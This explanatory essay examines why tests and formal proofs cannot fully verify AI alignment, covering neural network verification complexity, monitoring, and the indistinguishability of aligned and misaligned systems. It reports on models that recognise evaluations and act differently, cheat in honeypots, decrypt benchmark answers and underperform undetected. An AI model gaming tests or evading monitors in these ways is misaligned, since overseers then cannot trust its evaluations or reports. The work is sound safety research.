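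With a good enough model of the system, an observer can even confirm that something never happens. Suppose the shop permanently removes the agent's access to email and the internet, and engineers know that the agent has no other way to reach an outsider. If the trace up to that moment contains no leak, every run compatible with it is free of leaks, so the observer knows that the agent never sends customer data to an outsider. This proof holds only if the engineers are right that the agent has no other way to reach an outsider.

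Bollig uses four small systems to show how much depends on the model. In a version for the shop, each system is a payment server that writes N ("normal") or R ("recovery mode") to its log every minute. A fault may occur once, and the log never records it directly. Without a fault, each server writes N forever.

| Server | Log if a fault strikes in minute 3 | When the observer knows of the fault | What 60 minutes of N prove |
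|---|---|---|---|
| A | N N N N R R R ... | Two minutes later | No fault in the first 58 minutes |
| B | N N N N N N N ... | Never | Nothing about faults |
| C | N N (blank) N N N N ... | At once | No fault so far |
| D | N N N, then N for any finite time, then R forever | Eventually, with no limit on the delay | Nothing about faults |

With server A, a fault always leads to an R two minutes later, so an observer who sees an N in minute 60 can conclude that no fault struck in minute 58 or earlier. With server C, a blank reveals a fault, provided that the observer counts the minutes. (Bollig writes that none of the four systems reveals a fault immediately, but server C does, because no run without a fault contains a blank.) A supplier could truthfully say that monitoring detects every fault in server D, even though detection might take a year.

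Server B matters most for the question of proof, because its runs with a fault and its runs without one produce exactly the same log. Watching for longer or writing a cleverer monitor doesn't help, because any program that reads the log gets the same input in both cases. Only a new sensor that records a trace of the fault would help. The same structure can be useful when a designer wants to keep an event secret. Bollig presents an almost identical system as an example of opacity, which means that no observer can ever infer the secret event.

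An hour of N's is therefore a proof for two of these servers and useless for the other two, and the shop can't tell from the log which case it is in. Someone has to analyse the model in advance to find out. Algorithms can do this for systems with a finite number of states. Nobody has a comparable description of everything a language model might write, so a monitor of the refund agent usually has to assume that anything could come next. Two whole AI systems can also be indistinguishable in the same way as server B's runs.

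### Rice's theorem

Analysis in advance works on a system's code or its network's weights. It can prove that something never happens because it can cover runs that never take place. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved a general limit on such analysis. If a property depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

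No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it leaks data. Suppose a perfect leak checker existed. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with no connection to the outside and then, if P finishes, emails a customer's address to a stranger. The new program leaks data if and only if P finishes, so the leak checker could determine whether any given program finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

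The theorem rules out a single checker that gives the right answer for all programs, but it still allows proofs about particular programs and checkers that sometimes answer "I can't tell". It also assumes that programs have unlimited memory. Agarwal (2026) acknowledges in *No Certificate for Alignment* that the theorem therefore doesn't cover deployed language models, which process a limited amount of text at limited numerical precision. In principle, someone could check such a model on every input it can take, and the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

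### Checking a neural network exactly

Most research on this cost concerns ReLU networks. Each unit in such a network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. It passes on the total if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a tiny example that outputs the larger of two numbers x and y:

output = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y)

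For positive inputs, the last two terms sum to y. Suppose both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1, and an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.

Interval bound propagation, a method that takes little compute, works out the range of each unit in turn. The difference x − y lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the first unit outputs at most 0.5. Since y is at most 1, the output is at most 1.5. This bound is correct but too loose for the proof. The method adds the largest values of the two terms, which can't occur together because the first unit reaches 0.5 only if y is 0.5. An exact method treats the two states of the first unit separately. If the unit is on, the output is (x − y) + y = x. If it is off, the output is y. Both x and y are at most 1, which completes the proof.

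Within each case the network is linear, which makes the problem easy, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of units. Thirty units that can each be on or off have more than a billion combinations. Some of these can't occur, and good software skips many others, but no known method avoids the exponential growth in general.

The exact question is whether some permitted input produces a forbidden output. This problem is in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, because anyone who has such an input can run the network and see the forbidden output. It is also NP-complete, which means that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) credits this result to the paper that introduced Reluplex,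 an early exact verifier. The proof in that paper translates 3-SAT, a standard problem about whether a logical formula can be true, into a question about a network.

Verification remains hard even for simple networks. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves this for networks with one layer of hidden units and a single output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves it for networks with only four units per layer. For networks that round their numbers to low precision, as many deployed ones do, *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) cites a proof that verification is PSPACE-hard, which most researchers believe is harder still.

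Refuting a claim is again easier than confirming it. A single bad input is a short proof that the network violates its specification, but nobody knows how to write an equally short proof, for every safe network, that no such input exists.

How hard verification is in practice depends a lot on the network. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, showed that for networks with one hidden layer, the time required grows only polynomially with the number of units if everything else, including the number of inputs, stays fixed. For example, in a network with two inputs and 100 hidden units, each unit switches on along a straight line in the plane of inputs. The 100 lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 pieces, which a laptop can check. With ten inputs the maximum rises to about 19 trillion, and even a small photograph has thousands of inputs.

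### NP-complete does not mean exponential

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* infers from NP-completeness that an exact verifier must take exponential time in the worst case. This common inference goes too far. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, so a polynomial-time method for NP-complete problems might exist. Even if none does, the worst-case running time could grow faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential.

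Researchers used to close this gap with the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It held that there is some constant c > 0 such that every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the hypothesis is false. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of the new algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, and a constant in the exponent, it is

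2^(n · log log n ÷ √(log n))

The exponent grows almost as fast as n, so this is far from polynomial. But it grows more slowly than n, so for every constant c > 0, the algorithm takes less than 2^(cn) time on large enough formulas.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, going through a network's linear pieces one by one is essentially the best possible verification method. The proof is still valid, but because the hypothesis is false, it no longer gives a reason to think that faster methods are impossible. The paper's NP-hardness results still hold because they don't depend on the hypothesis.

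Faster methods may still not exist, since a false hypothesis can have consequences that are true for other reasons. Fortnow also points out that the new algorithm brings no improvement for well-known problems such as Traveling Salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same could easily happen with network verification. Existing exact verifiers take exponential time in the worst case, but no one has proved that every exact verifier must.

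### The certification trilemma

Agarwal combines these results with an argument about testing. A certification procedure labels a system "aligned" or "unaligned". It is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system and complete if it never rejects an aligned one. It is tractable if its running time grows at most polynomially with the system's size. Agarwal argues that no procedure can be all three if alignment is defined over an open-ended range of inputs.

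The argument about testing uses a simple family of systems. Each takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, which means θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is misaligned, but they differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that tests no input in that range gets the same outputs from both, so it either certifies the misaligned system, which makes it unsound, or rejects the aligned one, which makes it incomplete.

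Agarwal also calculates how many good systems a sound verifier must reject. Suppose it tests n inputs. These divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps, and the widest gap has a width of at least 1/(n + 1). Now put the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems in the middle of that gap. Systems with thresholds on either side of the boundary, but inside the gap, give the same outputs on every test. A sound verifier has to reject them all, including the aligned half, which has a width of at least

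1/(2(n + 1))

With nine tests this is 0.05, and with 999 tests it is 0.0005. Because the figure is a share of all systems, it can make the error look smaller than it is. In the paper's illustration, a verifier tests the inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and the boundary is at 0.05. No test falls below 0.1, so the verifier mistakenly rejects 5% of all systems, but that 5% contains every aligned system.

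The bound depends on choosing the boundary after the tests. A real verifier has the specification before testing, so it can test the input 0.05. If the output is 1, then θ is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. If the output is 0, then θ is 0.05 or more, and the verifier rejects the system. The only aligned system it wrongly rejects is the one with θ at exactly 0.05. A verifier that can read θ from the system's parameters avoids that mistake.

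Access to a model's weights also weakens the general argument. Agarwal assumes that two systems with the same outputs on the tested inputs must get the same verdict. That holds for an outside auditor who can only query the model, but a developer can also inspect the weights, which can differ between systems whose tested outputs match. Agarwal claims that the barrier to testing would remain even if P equalled NP. In that case, however, a developer could check in polynomial time, soundly and completely, whether a ReLU network ever maps an input from one region to an output in another, provided both regions are described by linear inequalities. For requirements of this kind, the trilemma holds for auditors without access to the weights, and for developers only if P differs from NP.

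Giving up any one of the three properties makes the other two achievable. Exact solvers are sound and complete but can be very slow. Interval bound propagation is sound and fast but incomplete, as the network with two inputs showed. A procedure that certifies everything is complete and fast but unsound, which makes it useless. Agarwal puts proxy scores in this unsound group, along with benchmarks and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into bad behaviour. Some proxies are incomplete as well. The shop's similarity monitor also sets off alarms for correct replies in unusual words, so it is neither sound nor complete as a test of what the shop wants.

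Agarwal tried interval bound propagation on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. The method certified regions of up to 49% of the square's area. It could not certify a region of 64%, and for the whole square it could only guarantee an output of at least 0.0002. This mainly shows that the method's bounds are loose, though Agarwal presents it as confirmation of the trilemma. A network of this size has at most 529 linear pieces, so an exact solver could determine almost instantly whether it meets the requirement. The network also reached only 95% accuracy in training, so it may violate the requirement somewhere in the square, in which case the method was right not to certify the whole square.

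### One system and a strict checker

The trilemma concerns a procedure that must be right about every system. Engineers mostly need to certify one system, and they can redesign it until it passes. They can also tolerate a checker that rejects some good designs. For example, the type checkers in many programming languages reject some programs that would have run without error, and programmers routinely rewrite them. Rejecting good designs is a problem only if the checker accepts nothing useful, as when it stays sound by rejecting everything.

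The shop, for example, could put a small conventional program between the agent and the payment system. This gate reads the price and purchase date from the order record, and blocks any refund that is larger than the price or for goods bought more than 30 days ago. Suppose it handles refunds and prices in whole pounds up to £500 and purchases up to a year old, and refuses everything else. That leaves about 92 million combinations of refund, price and age, which a computer can try in minutes at most. If the gate's decision depends on nothing else, trying every combination proves whether it always enforces both rules.

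The proof holds whatever the language model writes and whatever its goals are, because the gate doesn't rely on the model to behave well. But the agent can still tell the customer with the kettle that no refund is due, and the gate won't stop it, because no money moves. So the shop can prove a limit on the damage its agent can do through refunds without proving anything about whether the agent is aligned.

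Engineers can take the same approach to a neural network through bounded verification, which checks the network on a limited region of inputs. They might prove that no small change to a particular set of images alters the network's classifications. The certificate then covers every input in the region, including those nobody has tried, but no input outside it. Agarwal thinks carrying out the verification is easier than making sure the region contains the inputs that will actually arrive. Such a region is difficult even to describe for a chatbot, because customers can type anything.

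Network size is another obstacle. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) doubted that the verification methods of the time would scale to networks with millions or billions of units, and proposed aiming for statistical guarantees about failure rates instead.

### What a successful proof leaves open

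Even a finished proof shows only that a system meets a written specification. In his notes on neural networks, Bollig asks when a program that classifies animals is correct. Presumably it should call a dog a dog, but proving that it does would require a mathematical definition of which pictures show dogs, and anyone who had one would hardly need the network. Other properties are easier to define. A classifier is robust if small changes to a picture don't change its answer, and one that decides who gets a loan is fair, in one sense, if it ignores sensitive features. But a robust classifier may still be wrong, because it can call a dog a cat and give the same answer after every small change.

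The shop is in the same position. "No refund larger than the price" is easy to specify, but "customers get the refunds they are due" is harder because it depends on what the shop promised and the kettle's condition. Engineers tend to prove the requirements they can write down, and a list of proved requirements can easily look more complete than it is.

A proof also depends on a model of the world. The proof about the gate assumes that the order record contains the right price and that one payment instruction leads to one payment. If the payment company's software resends an instruction after a lost connection, a customer might get the money twice even though the gate worked as proved.

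Many models involve probabilities. Suppose the payment company processes refunds once a day and, in the shop's model, each attempt has a 90% chance of success, independently of the others. The probability that three attempts all fail is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the shop can prove that 99.9% of refunds arrive within three days. If the true success rate falls to 70%, the proof still follows from the model, but the model no longer matches reality, and only 97.3% of refunds arrive in that time.

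### Monitoring whether the model still fits

*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check, while a system runs, how well a model's predictions fit that system, which is what the paper means by "alignment". At each step, the monitor takes the model's probabilities for the next state and uses a scoring rule to grade them against the state that occurs.

One of the rules they use is the Brier score. For each possible outcome, the monitor takes the probability the model gave it, subtracts 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. The score is the sum of these squares, which lies between 0 and 2, and lower is better. With the shop's model, a successful attempt scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02, and a failed one scores (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. If the true success rate is 90%, the average score is 0.18. If it is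 70%, the average is 0.50, whereas a model that predicted 70% would average 0.42. The Brier score is "proper", meaning that no prediction has a better expected score than the true probabilities.

The monitor records single outcomes, not the true probabilities, so it can only estimate the expected score, which it reports as an interval around the average so far. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if it is calculated once, at a time fixed in advance. Someone who recalculates it after every payment and acts on the first surprising result will raise false alarms far more often than 5% of the time. Henzinger and colleagues therefore use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals constructed so that, if the user chooses the 95% level, the probability that every interval contains the true value is at least 95%. This works even if the system's behaviour changes over time or depends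 on its past.

This protection makes the intervals wide at first. If the shop's model has a true success rate of 90%, the paper's formula gives an average score of 0.18, with a margin of about ±0.42 after 100 payments, ±0.08 after 1,000 and ±0.02 after 10,000. The average also covers the whole history, so late changes affect it slowly. If the success rate fell to 70% after 10,000 payments, another 1,000 payments would move the average only from 0.18 to about 0.21.

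The average score is also hard to interpret alone, because it depends on how predictable the world is as well as on how good the model is. If the success rate rose to 95%, the model's prediction of 90% would be wrong, but its average score would improve from 0.18 to 0.10. Henzinger and colleagues recommend a second monitor that compares the model with a reference model on the same observations. The reference might be a cautious older model or one that assigns every outcome the same probability.

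They tested this comparison on eight standard examples of randomised systems, using models they had deliberately corrupted. When they inverted the probabilities, so that likely events became unlikely, the monitor needed 29 to 52 observations on average to identify the corrupted model as worse than the true one. When they added a little random noise, it needed 71 to 105 observations in five of the examples, and in the other three it still had not distinguished the two models after 1,000. The monitor therefore detects a badly wrong model quickly but may miss a slightly wrong one for a long time. In a real deployment, nobody has the true model to compare with, so the reference will itself be imperfect.

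A safety proof may depend on the claim that a system never leaves a certain set of safe states. One observed departure invalidates that proof, although it barely changes an average over thousands of steps. Henzinger and colleagues let users give such events more weight, and in a small example the weighted monitor detected the dangerous error sooner than the ordinary one. If the model rules an event out, as the shop's model does with double payments, a single occurrence is a bad prefix for the model and no statistics are needed.

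A model can fit an agent well in this sense even if the agent behaves badly. If a model predicts that an agent will cheat one customer in twenty, and the agent does exactly that, the two are perfectly aligned by this definition. The intervals also describe only the fit so far, and Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that little follows about the future without assumptions about the environment. The method also requires the monitor to observe every state that the model describes. The shop can see whether a payment went through, but if its model also described the agent's goal, the shop would have no observation to check that part of the prediction against.

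## Aligned and misaligned systems that give the same readings

Suppose the shop can choose between two refund agents. One always pays customers what they are due. The other does the same while the monitor is running, but turns customers away whenever the monitor is down. If the shop only has records from times when the monitor was running, the two agents' records will be identical, and so will any score the shop computes from them. Similarly, payment server B's log was identical with and without a fault.

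### The argument

The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have only finitely many observations of a system.
2. Several hypotheses about the system fit those observations.
3. Some of those hypotheses describe misaligned systems.
4. So the observations do not single out alignment.

A shop with a million recorded sessions still has no record of how its agent would answer most of the messages a customer could type. If a hypothesis about the agent fits the record, changing what it predicts for a situation outside the record produces another hypothesis that fits equally well. Philosophers call this the underdetermination of theory by evidence. If the agent could do harm in that situation, one such change is enough to describe a misaligned system. The argument that aligned and misaligned systems can give the same readings is therefore valid, and its premises are true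 of practically every AI system in use.

The conclusion leaves open how probable the misaligned hypotheses are. By Bayes's rule, an observation can't change the odds between two hypotheses that give it the same probability. If the shop initially thought the honest agent was 100 times as likely as the one that exploits outages, a year of faultless monitored sessions leaves the odds at 100 to 1. Those sessions are still strong evidence against agents that cheat while the monitor is running.

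### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, turns this argument into a theorem. It uses the following definitions:

- An evaluation regime is a finite test procedure, together with the interactions that can occur in it.
- An alignment hypothesis describes how a system would behave in every possible interaction.
- A system is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on information that correlates with the evaluation regime.
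- Two hypotheses are behaviourally equivalent under a regime if they give every possible test record the same probability.

Santos-Grueiro calls two hypotheses about alignment normatively indistinguishable when nothing the evaluator can observe separates them. An agent can be evaluation-aware in this sense without thinking about tests. For example, it counts as evaluation-aware if the shop's test orders all have numbers starting with 000 and it happens to treat such orders differently.

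The theorem makes three assumptions. The evaluator observes only a finite part of the possible interactions. The hypotheses include systems that can respond to signs of evaluation. And two of the hypotheses agree on everything that can happen in the test but differ elsewhere. It follows that no test within the regime can tell those two apart. The proof takes only a few lines. The probability of a test record is

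P(record) = P(input 1) × P(action 1) × P(input 2) × P(action 2) × ...

averaged over the signs of evaluation that the agent might receive. The evaluator chooses inputs in the same way under both hypotheses, and both give each action the same probability, so the products are equal.

The proof depends almost entirely on the assumption that there is a pair of systems, one aligned and one misaligned, that give the same readings. Santos-Grueiro defends this assumption by arguing that a rich enough set of hypotheses will always contain such a pair, which is the same step as changing a prediction outside the record. The proof doesn't need evaluation awareness. Two agents that differ only in how they treat customers who write in Portuguese meet the theorem's conditions if nobody tests them in Portuguese. Awareness matters in practice because if an agent responds to signs of a test, further tests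 with the same signs won't reveal anything new, whereas the shop can fix the gap in its language tests by testing in Portuguese.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much a system's behaviour can differ between tests and real use. If the two are equally common, then

V ≤ √(2 × I)

Here V is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any kind of action. I is the mutual information between the setting and the signs the agent receives, or how much those signs reveal about the setting. With natural logarithms, a sign that is right 80% of the time gives an I of about 0.19, so V is at most 0.62. An agent that cheats whenever the sign points to real use comes close to this limit, because it cheats in 80% of real sessions and 20% of tests, a difference of 0.60. If the sign is right only 55% of the time, V is at most 0.10.

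Making tests resemble real use therefore limits the problem, but may not limit the harm enough. A sign that carries as little information as the 55% one might appear in one real session in 70 and never in a test. An agent that cheated in exactly those sessions would never cheat in a test.

### Two demonstrations

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a simulated agent that has to reach a goal on a 10 × 10 grid without stepping in lava. Blue guardrails always mark the bridge across the lava in the test layouts, but only half the time in the deployment layouts. One version of the agent always avoids the lava, while another takes the safe path if it detects enough guardrails and a risky shortcut if it doesn't. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.381%. A tester who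 had removed the guardrails from a few test layouts would have found the difference almost immediately.

The other demonstration uses Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight language model. Santos-Grueiro trained it to output the label "refuse" when its instructions signalled an evaluation and "comply" when they signalled deployment. The labels stood in for real behaviour, and the model produced no harmful content. On prompts not used in training, it chose the intended label every time in both settings. If tested only with the evaluation signal, it would have looked like a model that always refuses.

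The results were much messier when Santos-Grueiro reworded the signals, with the model giving the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. Rewording mostly broke the output format, as 1,920 of the outputs contained neither label. Of the 960 that did contain one, 959 were "refuse", including 501 of the 502 where the signal was supposed to mean deployment. The paper subtracts the 15.9% from 100% to get a "policy risk gap" of 84 points, which it interprets as the share of cases in which the model switched to a different policy, but most of that gap comes from the outputs with no label.

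The experiment with the original wording shows that a language model can pass a test perfectly and behave differently outside it. But Santos-Grueiro deliberately trained the model to do this, so the experiment doesn't show how often it happens by accident.

### Stones and simpler explanations

Every science faces underdetermination. Every stone anyone has dropped has fallen, which fits the hypothesis that stones always fall, but also the hypothesis that they will stop falling next Tuesday. People rightly dismiss the second hypothesis because it adds an exception for no reason. The shop could likewise give more weight to the hypothesis that the agent simply pays customers than to the hypothesis that it pays them except during monitor outages.

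This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that tests are worthless, or that a system with a clean record is as likely to be misaligned as aligned. It is weaker for AI systems than for stones because an AI system, unlike a stone, may get plenty of clues that it is being tested, and developers train and select systems partly by their test results. An agent that behaves well only in tests scores as highly as one that always behaves well, so selecting for high scores can't favour the better agent.

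The exception also adds little complexity if the model already recognises tests for other reasons. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that, during training aimed purely at capabilities, OpenAI's o3 model began to reason about how people would grade or oversee it. A model like that already has most of what it needs to treat tests differently.

Santos-Grueiro responds to the appeal to simplicity by pointing out that Llama learned its switch easily with standard training methods. Ordinary training can therefore produce such a system when someone trains for it, but the experiment doesn't show how often that happens when nobody is trying to, which the shop would need to know. Simplicity gives the shop some reason to favour the honest agent, but how much depends on what training tends to produce.

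### What developers know about training

Developers choose the training data and rewards, and their knowledge of what training tends to produce is relevant evidence about whether an agent is aligned. If nobody trained the agent to check whether the monitor is running, and it never had anything to gain from an outage, it is more likely to be the honest agent. But training mostly rewards what a system does, and many internal mechanisms can produce the same rewarded behaviour. A developer can know every example in the training data without knowing which of those mechanisms the model has learned.

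In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considers it "very unlikely" that the models covered have severe misalignment that is present across situations and has gone unnoticed. It gives four reasons for this. Its knowledge of the specific training processes and its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial each make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones each make it "unlikely".

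Together, the reasons can justify more confidence than any one of them alone, as long as they don't all fail at once. Some of them might fail together, because if models can hide misalignment from Anthropic's tests, the assessment of the current models and much of the experience with earlier ones are both unreliable. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of the report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

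In September 2026 Anthropic changed its description of the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The models' behaviour therefore led Anthropic to revise a judgement that it had based partly on knowledge of their training.

### Why one run cannot settle the matter

The shop could try to write its worry down as a requirement, such as "the agent behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching". The shop can check a rule like "the agent never sends customer data to an outsider" one trace at a time, but it can't check this requirement that way, because the requirement is about how runs relate to each other. Computer scientists call a requirement that applies to the whole set of traces the agent could produce a hyperproperty.

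Suppose a trace records that the monitor was running, a customer asked for a £40 refund and the agent paid it. Either of the shop's agents could have produced this trace. Telling them apart requires knowing what the agent would have done with the same request while the monitor was down. A monitor can't record that, however carefully it observes the actual session, and a million more monitored sessions wouldn't reveal it either.

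Engineers can use paired runs to test whether an agent behaves differently when it is watched. They start two copies of the agent from the same state, change only the sign that someone is watching, and compare the results. This is an advantage over testing people, since an employee can't repeat the same day under identical conditions without cameras. The engineers still need a record of both runs, so "unwatched" has to mean that the agent has no sign of being watched.

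If the agent always gives the same response to the same input, one pair with different outcomes shows that the agent violates the requirement. No finite number of matching pairs proves that the agent meets it, because the next pair might differ. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even if the agent ignores the sign. Engineers then need to do many runs of each kind and compare how often each outcome occurs.

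peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran a comparison of this kind on two Claude models. The task was a honeypot, a situation built to tempt the model into cheating. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with an extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. With that line, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share went from 57% to 53%.

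A drop from 34% to 7% is distinguishable from chance with about 20 runs of each kind, but a drop from 57% to 53% would need roughly 1,200 of each. Detecting small effects of being watched therefore takes many more runs, and peralice mentions that such experiments already cost a lot. The post describes its results, which took a couple of days' work, as very tentative. The extra line was the most telling of the changes tried in an earlier post.

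The 34% may also differ from the rate in real use. Fable 5.2 might have suspected a test in some of the runs without the extra line, in which case the experiment compared weaker suspicion with stronger suspicion. Paired runs show only the effect of the sign of a test that the experimenter changes. If a model recognises tests by their unusually tidy files, and the experimenter only adds or removes a sentence, the model can still recognise both runs as tests.

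### How often models recognise tests

Researchers can ask a model whether an interaction is a test. Li and colleagues showed 12 models up to 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether someone would use the output or score it. The researchers scored each transcript by the share of the model's answers that pointed to an evaluation. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 (0.5 is chance), with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested did better than the company's older ones.

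Some of this ability may have little to do with recognising tests. When Li and colleagues had six models judge real conversations, about 11% of the variation in scores depended on which model had written the replies. Every judge rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The choice of models in a set of transcripts can therefore make a judge look better or worse at spotting tests than it is. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble those a particular company's model has.

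Li and colleagues treat the results of asking a model whether it is being tested as an upper bound, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly, which they didn't test.

Researchers can also read what a model writes while it works. This gives a lower bound on how often the model recognises a test, because it can recognise one without mentioning it. Li and colleagues note that models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests in under 1% of cases, but don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of them.

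Finally, researchers can look for signs of awareness in a model's internal states. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report its developer published with the model), describes an early use of this method. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the stricter count used in later Anthropic cards. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made.

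| Model | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Runs in tests for scheming where the written reasoning mentions evaluation | Up to one third |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Written awareness, from earlier to later in training | 20% to 80% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Transcripts with internal signs that the model suspects a test | About 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Transcripts where internal readings link awareness to a choice | 32% |
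| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% |

The 2025 figures for the two Sonnet models come from Li and colleagues' summary of earlier work. The rise from 32% to 43% suggests a trend, since the method was the same. The rise from 29% to 32% is weak evidence of one, because the figure for Mythos Preview includes any private suspicion of a test, while the later figures include only suspicion that affected a choice.

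*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among these models and attributes the finding to Neo Research.

### Acting on the recognition

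A model that writes "this is probably a test" may still act exactly as it would have otherwise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore distinguishes verbalised metagaming from oversight gaming. Verbalised metagaming is written reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. In oversight gaming, the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result should mean. OpenAI considers metagaming harmless in itself but a prerequisite for getting around monitoring.

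Several results suggest that a model's behaviour often changes little when it recognises that it is being observed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a "compliance gap" above 1%. This gap is the difference in how readily a model goes along with requests when it thinks it is being observed and when it doesn't. The paper also cites a finding that awareness of evaluation, when a model expresses it in writing, has a limited effect on behaviour.

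When behaviour does change in an evaluation, it can get worse. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in evaluations than in comparable real situations. The gaps were largest for the models that most often wrote down a mistaken idea of what the test was for. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation or a false one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

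This may help explain the drop in Fable 5.2's cheating. In the added line, peralice mentioned a test and also said that it measures "agent behaviour", which nearly gives away its purpose. To separate the two effects, someone would have to repeat the experiment with a line that mentions a test without giving its purpose.

A model that recognizes a test can also answer correctly without using the skill the test is meant to measure. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Correct answers obtained that way don't show that the model is good at searching.

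A high rate of test awareness therefore doesn't show how far to adjust a test score, or even in which direction. This is cheema's main complaint about the system card for Mythos 5.2. The 43% figure counts transcripts in which awareness affected a choice, but the card gives little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. The audit results are still valid if the model would have behaved well in all of those transcripts anyway, but they are badly misleading if a third of its good behaviour depended on suspecting a test.

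Written reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than its predecessor did, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text, and its alignment tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. But if a future model mentions less often that it may be in a test, its developer will need other evidence to know whether it also suspects this less often.

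A model's account of its own work can make good and bad runs look alike. When peralice skimmed the Fable 5.2 runs that an automatic grader had flagged as cheating, they seemed to be false alarms. Closer inspection showed that the model's descriptions of its solutions used slightly different numbers from its code, and that the difference mattered.

### Looking inside the model

Readings of internal states may distinguish two systems that give the same outputs, and Santos-Grueiro proposes adding these states to the test record. An agent that exploits outages has to represent whether the monitor is running, and that representation has to influence how it handles refunds, which it would not do in the honest agent. An evaluator who could measure this influence could tell the two agents apart during an ordinary monitored session.

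Finding a difference between two systems' internal states is easier than knowing what it means. An honest agent may well represent whether the monitor is running, for instance so that it can report an outage. Two honest agents from different developers will also have very different internal states. The evaluator needs to know which patterns lead to bad behaviour, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current interpretability tools can identify them reliably.

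Measurements of internal states are also finite observations. If two systems have the same outputs and internal states throughout a test but differ elsewhere, the theorem's proof still applies. For example, a model might behave badly only after someone types a certain password. Until then, its internal states may look much like those of a harmless model.

A developer can also inspect the network's weights, which must differ between any two models that would ever respond differently. But the developer still has to work out what billions of numbers imply about behaviour, which is subject to the computing demands in Agarwal's trilemma.

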